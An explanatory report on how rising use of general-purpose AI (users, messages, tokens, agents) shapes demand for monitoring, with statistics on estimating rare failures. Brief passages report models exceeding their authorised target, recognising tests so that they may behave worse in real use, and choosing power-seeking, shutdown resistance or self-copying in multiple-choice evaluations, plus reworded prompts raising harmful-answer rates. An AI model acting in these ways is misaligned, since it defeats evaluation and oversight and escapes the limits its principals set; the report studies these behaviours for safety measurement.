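# How the scale of general-purpose AI use drives demand for risk monitoring and oversight

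## How wider use could create demand for oversight

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, explaining tax forms and writing computer code, whereas a chess program only plays chess. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in a speech that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026, which may include users of products other than ChatGPT.

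A twelvefold increase in users may lead to much more oversight, which here means risk assessment, monitoring and incident handling by companies or public authorities. But any such effect would depend on several intermediate steps, and AI also changed in other ways over the same years.

### Developers, deployers and users

A developer is a company that trains a model and offers it to others, as OpenAI does. The EU's AI Act calls such a company a "provider". That term also covers a body that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* text. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers, such as a furniture shop with a chatbot on its website.

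The shop probably hasn't trained a model of its own. Its website passes each customer's question to a developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The website then displays the answer, and the customer may never learn whose model wrote it.

Consumer use covers individuals on free or personal accounts, such as a student asking for help with fractions. Business use runs through accounts or software that an organisation pays for and administers, such as when a law firm buys access for its staff and decides who may log in. A shop's chatbot also counts as business use, although the person typing is a member of the public. OpenAI reported in 2026 that business use brought in more than 40% of its revenue.

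An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps with little human input. If someone asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon, it might search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the forms and pay. One request can set off dozens of actions, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much an agent does.

### From a flagged message to a decision

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), illustrates this with a chemical plant. The risk from an explosion is greater if the same plant is in a densely populated area. The case for linking oversight to the number of users similarly starts from the idea that an AI system can pose more risk when more people use it, even if the system itself doesn't change.

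Suppose that over two weeks, a man writes to a chatbot from a personal account about a former colleague. At first he complains, but later he asks when offices usually close, and then where buildings tend to have cameras. Before any of this happens, the developer has to carry out a risk assessment, judging how likely users are to seek help with violence, how serious the result could be, and what the model should refuse. Testers may also attack the system to find its weak spots, which is called red-teaming.

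Monitoring, the continuing observation of a system in use, begins once the man starts typing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one company's approach. Automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), scan what users write and how they behave for signs of rule-breaking. The man's messages may not look alarming individually, and OpenAI writes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. If a tool flags his account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange along with its context and any earlier pattern of behavior. If he is planning a crime novel, the flag was a false positive (a harmless case marked as harmful), and the reviewer dismisses it.

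If the reviewer finds a serious breach, incident handling begins. OpenAI may close the man's account and any others he holds, and he may appeal. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further, and it notifies the police if the danger to another person looks imminent and credible. Incident handling also includes later fixes, such as changing the detection tools or the criteria for escalating a case.

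Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The man's conversation with the chatbot would be a hazard if the developer stopped him in time, but it would become an incident if he used the chatbot's answers to attack his colleague. The definition covers deliberate misuse and treats psychological harm as harm to health. Perset and Aranda also note that small incidents may add up to a serious one, which matters for a product with a very large number of users.

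Wider use increases some of these activities more than others. A classifier has to run on every message, and human reviewers have to spend time on every flag that reaches them. But much of the work of assessing a new model stays about the same whether a thousand people or a billion go on to use it.

### Need and effective demand

Oversight is needed wherever it could reduce some harm, but that need becomes effective demand only when somebody with money or power insists on it, through a legal duty, a budget, a staff post, a lawsuit or public pressure that a company cannot ignore. Economists similarly distinguish between wanting something and being able to pay for it.

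The need for oversight can go unmet for a long time, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain as a market failure in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide. Private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The injured person is often not a customer. Someone whose face appears in an AI-generated sexual image, for example, is harmed by a product that somebody else uses, and cannot punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. A firm that holds back a model for more testing may also lose customers to a rival that does not. Lawsuits could correct some of this, but responsibility is spread over the developer, the builder of the application, the deployer and the user, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law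 is adequate.

Some harms create little need, in the sense used here, because monitoring could do little about them. For example, early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, but a reviewer would not find that harm by reading one flagged conversation.

Demand for monitoring can also exceed the need for it. A bank might require monitoring from a software supplier because its own auditors expect it, whatever the supplier's record. Signs of demand inside organisations therefore need careful interpretation. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor systems after release. But people who attend a workshop on monitoring are likely to care about it already, and wanting guidance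 does not mean that their organisations have budgeted for monitoring.

### The chain from use to oversight

The argument is that more use leads to more harmful events, even if the rate of harm stays constant, and that more cases are then detected, which creates pressure for more oversight and eventually produces it. The OECD (2023) relied on the first step when it wrote that, because of widespread use, "a surge in such incidents can be expected". Perset and Aranda likewise write that the potential for harm increases as AI systems become more widely used. Both papers were written to define terms, and they give the claim as a reason for doing so without measuring it.

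As far as detection, the chain is multiplication:

known cases = amount of use × harmful events per unit of use × share of those events that someone detects

If there were one dangerous exchange per million users each week, a rate invented for illustration, 100 million users would produce about 100 a week and 1.2 billion would produce about 1,200. But the rate may change as use grows. Developers improve their safeguards, which could lower it, and Bengio and colleagues report that attacks designed to get around safeguards succeed less often than they did, though still fairly often. People who took up AI late may also use it differently from the enthusiasts of 2023, which could raise or lower the rate. The rate could also rise when many applications rely on one model, because a single fault can spread to all of them at once, causing bursts of harm that an average does not show.

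Much harmful use of AI can go undetected. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them. Users of hosted services sometimes break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. If a company keeps the same number of reviewers while its traffic grows tenfold, either the reviewers see a smaller share of the suspicious cases or software has to make more of the decisions.

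Detected cases do not always create pressure for oversight, because outsiders may never hear of them. OpenAI writes that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen directly between the company and the user. One case that reaches a court could create more pressure than a thousand such bans, which may keep the company's staff busy without affecting legislators, journalists or customers. Pressure may therefore depend on the worst or most vivid case that becomes public and have little to do with the total number of cases.

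A company may respond to pressure by withdrawing a feature, settling a claim or issuing a statement rather than by accepting oversight. Legislatures often take years to pass a law, while models change from month to month. Promises of oversight may also not be fully kept. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Oversight can also create demand for more oversight. A better classifier finds more cases, and the higher count may then justify more reviewers, even if the number of users stays the same. Oversight may also increase use. NIST calls monitoring after release "a crucial practice for confident, wide-spread AI adoption", which implies that good oversight brings in users. For example, a bank that refuses to use a chatbot without audit logs may adopt one that has them. Oversight and use would then rise together, even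 though the growth in use had not caused the growth in oversight.

### Rival explanations

The most serious rival explanation is that oversight follows what models can do rather than how many people use them. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They ran these tests before the public had used the models. The companies were acting on their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, in which a developer commits to stronger measures if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Capability triggers of this kind don't depend on the number of users. That number may still affect the size of the danger, since a model that could help one novice in a million is a different problem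 with a thousand users than with a billion.

Autonomy is related to wider use but could create demand for oversight separately. Bengio and colleagues point out that when an agent acts on its own, people have less time to step in before a mistake does damage. A few thousand people using agents might therefore need closer monitoring than millions asking for recipes.

New product features can change the rate of harm even when the number of users stays the same. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. If a company made such a change to a popular chatbot, harm could rise within days, and an observer who saw only user numbers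 might mistakenly attribute the increase to user growth.

Better detection raises the number of known cases even if harm does not increase. Reports of criminals using AI in cyberattacks became more frequent and more detailed during 2025, but more developers also began to publish regularly on such threats that year. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the increase in reports came from more criminal use rather than more publishing.

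Political and press attention can shift independently of how many people use AI. OpenAI begins its account of how it monitors for violence with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against officials, and mentions scale later, as the context for its automated tools. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, the most capable systems. They raised this concern about capability when ChatGPT had less than a tenth of the users that OpenAI counts today.

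All of these factors grew alongside use, and they reinforce one another. A more capable model attracts more users, and more users attract more reporters. A graph showing users and safety staff both increasing is therefore almost no evidence that one caused the other. A far better test would be a period when use grew while the model, its features and the detection tools stayed the same. Such periods are rare because developers keep changing all three.

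### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the rate of harm per use, and usage counts measure only the number of uses. Probability theory shows what would follow if the rate were constant, and forecasting experiments can test whether rare failures occur as often as a small sample predicts. Neither can establish that the rate has held steady in public use.

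Developers' own records are the best source for measuring how common a problem is, because only the developer of a hosted service is likely to have both the flagged cases and the total use to divide them by. The result is a prevalence, the share of users or messages that show the problem during a stated period. However, the same company decides what counts as harmful, how hard to look and what to publish.

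Incident databases and press counts record what outsiders noticed. They usually lack a figure for total AI use to compare against, and a rise in the counts may reflect more reporters covering the subject. They are therefore more useful for measuring attention than harm. Opinion polls also show whether the public is worried, which is better evidence of pressure for oversight than of harm.

Case reports show the order of events. If a company left its rules alone through a year of rapid growth, then changed them a week after one death, that suggests the severity or publicity of the case prompted the change, rather than growth. But case reports overrepresent incidents that led to change, because few people write up the others.

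Surveys of businesses can show whether firms that use AI more also assign more staff and money to monitoring it, though firm size could explain such a link because large firms tend to do more of both. Contracts and technical arrangements determine who can see a conversation, and therefore whether a developer or a deployer could meet demand for monitoring. Laws are the clearest form of effective demand. Their wording helps separate the explanations for that demand, because legislatures must choose whether a duty begins at a certain number of users, at a certain level of capability, or after a serious incident.

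## How the volume of AI use is counted

AI use can be measured by the number of people, messages, words processed or agents running, and these have grown at very different speeds. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion in September 2026, an increase of about 70%. The amount of text that Google's AI systems process has been growing about tenfold a year, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The choice of measure can therefore affect whether harm appears to have kept pace with use.

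### Accounts and active users

The simplest unit for counting AI use is the registered account. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than a million within five days of its release in November 2022. People who register and never come back still have accounts, so the total can keep growing even if people lose interest.

Companies usually announce active users, the people or accounts that used a service at least once in a given period. Definitions vary, even within one company. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a weekly active user is someone who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, and the figures exclude anyone under 18. OpenAI published these figures only as growth since July 2023, so they show that use grew fastest in Africa and Asia but not how many users either continent has.

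OpenAI counts logins and browsers, which don't correspond exactly to people. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count to be somewhat too high for this reason. Someone who uses ChatGPT with both a work and a personal email address counts twice. OpenAI recognises people who don't log in by their browser cookies, so someone who clears their cookies counts as a new user on their next visit. A family that shares one account counts as one user, which lowers the total. People who talk to an OpenAI model through a shop's website don't appear in ChatGPT's total.

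An app's weekly user count can be much lower than its monthly count. If 100 million people open an app every day, it has 100 million users by either measure. If they each open it once every four weeks, spread evenly across the days, it has 100 million monthly users but only 25 million weekly ones. Over a four-week month, the average weekly figure is between a quarter of the monthly figure and all of it.

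This range is wide enough to make comparisons between companies unreliable. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* gives 56 million monthly users for Claude, the chatbot of the American developer Anthropic, in the second quarter of 2026. That could mean anything from 14 million to 56 million weekly users. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users could therefore be anywhere from 21 to 86 times as many as Claude's, even if both figures were from the same month.

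Outside estimates often cover only part of a service. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had 1 billion monthly users in May 2026, according to btw.media's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly app users*. An estimate of app users leaves out people who use ChatGPT only in a browser. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) refers to "more than 1 billion people" using ChatGPT, but doesn't specify the time period.

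### Messages

Message volume tracks the monitoring workload more closely than the number of users does, because classifiers scan every message. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had the complete totals for ChatGPT's consumer plans, then called Free, Plus and Pro.

| Average day in the week ending 26 June | Non-work messages | Work messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
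| 2024 | 238 million (53%) | 213 million (47%) | 451 million |
| 2025 | 1,911 million (73%) | 716 million (27%) | 2,627 million |
| Growth | 8.0 times | 3.4 times | 5.8 times |

Work messages more than tripled, although their share fell. The share fell mostly because existing users increasingly turned to ChatGPT for other things, and much less because new users had different habits. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that messages per active user rose over time in every group. By July 2025, the average weekly user was sending about 26 messages a week. If harm per message had stayed constant, total harm would therefore have grown faster than the number of users.

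The totals are exact counts, but the division into work and non-work is an estimate. The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and took one message from each. A tool based on a language model first removed personal information. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then read each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own, and judged whether it was likely to be part of someone's job. The instructions gave "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Other classifiers sorted messages by topic and by what the user wanted.

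Nobody on the research team read users' messages. The team checked the classifiers by comparing their output with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. Those users knew strangers might read what they wrote, so the classifiers may be less accurate on private conversations.

The researchers also studied users' jobs, using public employment information that an outside vendor gathered on roughly 130,000 of them. The researchers could analyse this information only in a "data clean room", a system that runs pre-approved calculations without showing either side the other's records. The vendor allowed no results for groups of fewer than 100 people and deleted its data when the study ended.

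Nearly 80% of messages involved practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, but at the volume of June 2025 that share would amount to about 50 million messages a day.

The classified sample has gaps that matter for oversight. It excludes users who gave their age as under 18, users who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. These exclusions protect privacy and probably do little damage to a study of how ChatGPT helps office workers. But excluding banned accounts removes some of the worst use that OpenAI has found, and users may be more likely to delete conversations about crimes than about everyday topics. Children's use also matters for safety, but the sample includes only children who gave a false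 age or none.

The rate of harm in this sample could therefore understate the rate for ChatGPT as a whole. In a hypothetical case, if one message in 10,000 in the sample were harmful, applying that rate to all messages would give about 263,000 harmful messages a day at the volume of June 2025. If a tenth of all messages fell outside the sample and were harmful five times as often, the true number would be about 368,000.

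OpenAI now publishes similar data regularly as OpenAI Signals. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts up to September 2026. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company raised its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and recalculated earlier months. In the new series, the non-work share rises from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. The older series put the share at 73% in June 2025, but the difference between that figure and the latest one may come entirely from the change in method, rather than a fall in non-work use.

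Signals is not well suited to studying rare harms. OpenAI adds random noise to the figures to prevent anyone from identifying individuals, and it withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer requests. This barely affects a broad topic such as writing, but a dangerous kind of request that appears 40 times in a million messages would not show up. Signals also mostly gives shares and rankings. For example, it ranks countries by messages per person without giving the number of messages, so outsiders can't calculate how many each country sends.

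### Tokens

A message count gives "Thanks" the same weight as a request to summarise a 300-page contract, whereas a token count reflects how much text each involves. A token is a unit of text equal to roughly three-quarters of an English word, and developers generally charge for API use by the token.

Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that Google had recently announced it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its platforms. Exponential View, a research and newsletter business, estimated that all providers combined were processing about 5 billion a second. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year.

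These totals probably include both the text that models read and the text they write. For ordinary requests, Epoch AI assumes that a model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, which would mean Google's systems write only about 130 million tokens a second. Google's figure also includes the summaries shown with search results, which many people see without choosing to use AI. Models also differ in size and ability, so a billion tokens from a small, cheap model may bring different risks from a billion from the most capable one.

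Token counts are useful for estimating how much computation monitoring will need, because a classifier takes longer to process more text. They are a poor measure of harm, since dangerous advice might take 50 tokens and a harmless novel 100,000. A tenfold increase in tokens could therefore mean ten times as many risky exchanges or much longer documents.

### Seats, business surveys and samples of conversations

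A paid business seat is a licence for one employee to use an AI product. Developers publish seat counts when they want to show how sales are going. A seat is good evidence that an employer has spent money, but a firm that buys 5,000 seats may have only 1,000 employees who use them. Access through an API usually needs no seats, so a bank's chatbot could answer a million customers without adding to the seat count.

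Employees also use their personal accounts for work. According to Rijo, 32.2% of requests from consumer accounts in September 2026 concerned work. Counts of business seats exclude this use, and the employer may not know about it.

Official statisticians measure AI use by surveying firms. The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of employers every two weeks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects annual results from firms with at least ten employees, which report whether they use any of several listed AI technologies. The US survey also includes very small firms, which could lower the share of firms it reports as using AI even if similar firms behaved the same in the US and the EU. Wording can also affect the results, because a manager who answers "no" to a general question about AI may recognise "speech recognition" on a list.

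The headline results of both surveys are shares of firms, which can be very different from shares of workers. For example, a town might have one firm with 910 employees and nine firms with ten employees each. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but that firm employs 91% of the workers, many of whom may never use AI themselves.

Surveys of individuals give different figures. PYMNTS put AI use among US adults at 54% in January 2026, up ten percentage points from a month earlier. A jump that large in one month may be due as much to the survey as to any change in behaviour.

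Developers' own data on AI use come from conversations. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies what people ask Claude to do, but it can't show what share of firms have adopted AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of the messages in their sample concerned programming, and they compare their results with an early Anthropic study in which programming accounted for 33% of work-related conversations.

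Much of this gap arises because the two figures use different denominators. Anthropic's researchers counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task, whereas the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, including those about recipes and homework. Programming, calculation and data analysis together made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025, still far below 33%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to the kinds of people who use each product.

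The ChatGPT study also shows how a count can miss use that moves to other products. Technical help fell from 12% of consumer messages to around 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents, which their data did not cover. An overseer who saw only consumer conversations might conclude that people were losing interest in AI for programming, even though such use was growing very rapidly elsewhere.

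### Agents

Agents can multiply AI use while the number of users stays the same. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures what OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents would cost at API prices. OpenAI was certainly not doubling its research staff every month, so nearly all the growth must have come from more use per person or more expensive models.

Counting users gives equal weight to heavy and light users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. That is an average of about 700 million tokens per employee, or more than 20 million a day. By contrast, the average ChatGPT user in 2025 sent about four messages a day.

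Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although Claude had only 56 million monthly users in the previous quarter. Some of that money paid for training new models, but businesses and their agents also use far more computing power than the number of chatbot users suggests.

Another approach is to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compares this capacity with ordinary computing capacity, which grew only 2.6 times. (Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.) The two can grow at different rates because agents often read much more than they write. A coding agent may have to keep a large program in view while it changes three lines, which requires memory and fast connections between chips as well as fast arithmetic.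 *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index that takes these requirements into account. The newest chips score especially well on it, which explains most of the faster growth.

The number of tokens that chips can write depends heavily on the length of each task. In May, Epoch AI modelled Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, all running one large open-weight model. The chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens to read, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as in some agents' work. The same analysis put capacity growth at 3.4 times a year, so the November estimate of 4.6 times also depends on how the analyst measures a chip's performance.

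Chip capacity can overstate AI use, because chips can stand idle or do other work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a more efficient one. They define an agent as one session running around the clock, so a ten-minute session that books a holiday would count as a tiny fraction of an agent. They are not certain that demand will grow fast enough to use all these agents.

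A company with 200 employees could run 10,000 agents that send emails and change files overnight, and each action might need a record that someone can check later. The number of actions, or the hours agents work unattended, would be a better measure of the oversight workload than the number of employees.

### The missing denominators

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by an amount of use, the denominator. If incidents triple in a year when the number of users doubles and the number of messages grows sixfold, incidents per user rise by half while incidents per message fall by half. A campaigner and a developer could each cite a correct figure and reach opposite conclusions.

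Outsiders often can't make either calculation, because developers decide which totals to publish and when. OpenAI (2026) gave the "lack of consistent, comparable information" about how people use AI tools as a reason for starting Signals. Developers' totals would also leave out a large part of the world's AI. Epoch AI notes that much computing power lies outside the leading companies, and that some of it probably runs open-weight models. There may be no count of how much people use these models on private machines.

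Researchers have found some ways to measure AI use without the developers' help. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared for a year, and its published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. Because the researchers know how many conversations they have, they can calculate the share on each subject. Health was the largest, at about one conversation in ten. But a person using ChatGPT to plan a fraud is unlikely to volunteer, so the panel is probably much better for studying health questions than crime.

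Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments collect the missing data and connect records of use with records of incidents. They draw partly on the example of medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration monitors how drugs affect the population and links this to individual doctors' observations, which helps it decide when to add a warning label or withdraw a product.

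Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by requesting the number of users and the total volume of use, broken down by industry and region. Application builders could report what people use AI for, such as therapy or screening job applicants, and how often the AI operates tools such as a web browser. Companies would also report how many requests they refuse and how many accounts they close. Reporting could be voluntary, but then most of the data would come from the companies most willing to cooperate. The alternative is to require reporting by law, and Stein and colleagues point to a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys.

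One of developers' two main objections is privacy, since people put personal details into their messages and expect them to stay private. Most of the figures on Stein and colleagues' list are totals that contain no personal information. They would collect chat logs only with consent and after removing identities, and they accept that people who know they are sharing their conversations may not be typical.

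The other reason for withholding usage figures is commercial. Competitors could use figures by industry or region to find where a developer is weak or where nobody is selling yet. A business that builds on a developer's model may also expect the developer to keep its usage confidential. Stein and colleagues reply that some disclosure might increase competition, and they warn that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

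Publishing overall totals poses little privacy risk. Nobody can reconstruct a conversation from the fact that ChatGPT received 2,627 million messages a day, and OpenAI allowed its researchers to publish that number. Companies have more commercial reason to withhold detailed breakdowns than totals, but a regulator could receive the breakdowns in confidence and publish only the rates calculated from them. Outside researchers would then have to trust the regulator's calculations.

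Misuse figures can also mislead, because better detection raises the count and may make a careful company appear more dangerous than a careless rival. Stein and colleagues worry that reporting these figures could encourage companies to look less hard for misuse. Companies have less reason to undercount when they report the total volume of use, unless extra duties depend on the total, as they do for the user numbers that large online platforms declare under EU law.

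## What probability theory predicts about rare failures

Multiplying the number of uses by a constant failure rate gives the expected number of failures. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of 2.627 billion messages a day, a rate of one dangerous answer per million messages would produce about 2,600 dangerous answers a day, or one every 33 seconds on average.

At this volume, failure rates that look almost identical in testing have very different consequences. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time with one that succeeds 99.999% of the time. A test of 100 questions would probably find no failures in either. In a million uses, the first model would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times. With ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, the first would fail 2.6 million times a day and the second 26,000 times.

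### The chance of at least one failure

For the most severe harms, it may matter more whether a failure happens at all than how many there are. If each use fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

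If an AI system has a one-in-a-million failure rate and is used a million times a day, the expected number of failures is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. About 37% of days have no failures, and some have two or three. The expected number of failures is close to the probability of at least one only when the expected number is far below one, though Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat them as equal in this example.

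The chance of at least one failure rises to 95% with three million uses and 99.995% with ten million. Beyond that, more use adds failures but hardly changes the chance of having at least one. If a single incident is enough to make a company or legislature act, growth from ten million uses to ten billion may add little pressure.

The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's task. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a 100-step task has about a 1% chance of at least one.

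### What clean tests can rule out

Developers rarely know the true failure rate before release. They may run thousands of tests and find no failures, which shows that the rate is low but not that it is zero.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate when n tests show no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

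| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 2,627 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7.9 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 78,810 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2,627 |
| 7.9 billion | 1 in 2.6 billion | 1 |

Even after 100,000 tests without a failure, a model used as much as ChatGPT could still fail nearly 79,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it would fail no more than once a day on average, a developer would need about as many failure-free tests as ChatGPT received messages in three days.

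The figure of 79,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds in further calculations can backfire, and that different supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations. After 100,000 tests without a failure, one common assumption gives an estimated rate of one in 200,000, which would mean about 13,000 failures a day. Another gives one in 100,000, or about 26,000 a day.

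Adding several bounds gives a result that is too pessimistic, a problem *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also describes. Suppose a developer checks the same 100,000 answers for 20 kinds of failure and finds none. Adding the 20 separate bounds of 3 in 100,000 gives 60 in 100,000. But the developer has seen no failures of any kind in 100,000 answers, so the bound for all 20 together is still 3 in 100,000.

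A reported failure rate of 0% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tests. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. With 100 independent runs, Astra's true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 3%. With 10,000 runs, the upper limit would be 0.03%. Either rate would be far below 48%, but the difference would matter if millions of people gave Astra such tasks.

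### Whether tests resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of requests that the model will receive after release. If testers ask only polite questions in English, 100,000 answers without a failure are little evidence of how often the model will fail with hostile users or people writing in Yoruba.

Small changes in wording can also change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues asked another model to rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the open-weight model Phi-4 was about one in a million. With the rewrite most likely to produce a harmful answer, it was 19%. This is a worst case rather than a typical one, but it shows that testing one wording many times may not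 be enough.

Tests can also exaggerate the failure rate. Developers often choose difficult prompts because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. It also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can recognise tests this easily could pass 100,000 of them and still behave worse in real use.

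### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74%.

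*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this randomness to predict failures that have not yet appeared. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer shows a particular behaviour. If a query produces 2 dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, its estimated elicitation probability is 0.2%. A tester who asks this query once will probably record a pass, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than a query that produces a dangerous answer once in a billion attempts.

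The researchers study how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 might have one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60.

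The full method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fits a straight line through them, and extends the line to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, but language models are not guaranteed to follow this pattern.

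Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving information about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. Another model generated 100,000 queries for each substance. The second was answering multiple-choice questions by choosing misaligned actions, such as gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's own files elsewhere. For these questions, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business might give a chatbot.

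They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000 in the misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the wider set of misuse tests, 72% were that close. The average error in that wider set, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

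The forecasts were more accurate for individual multiple-choice questions, with an average error of about 15%. But when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the main method was hardly better than the simple one.

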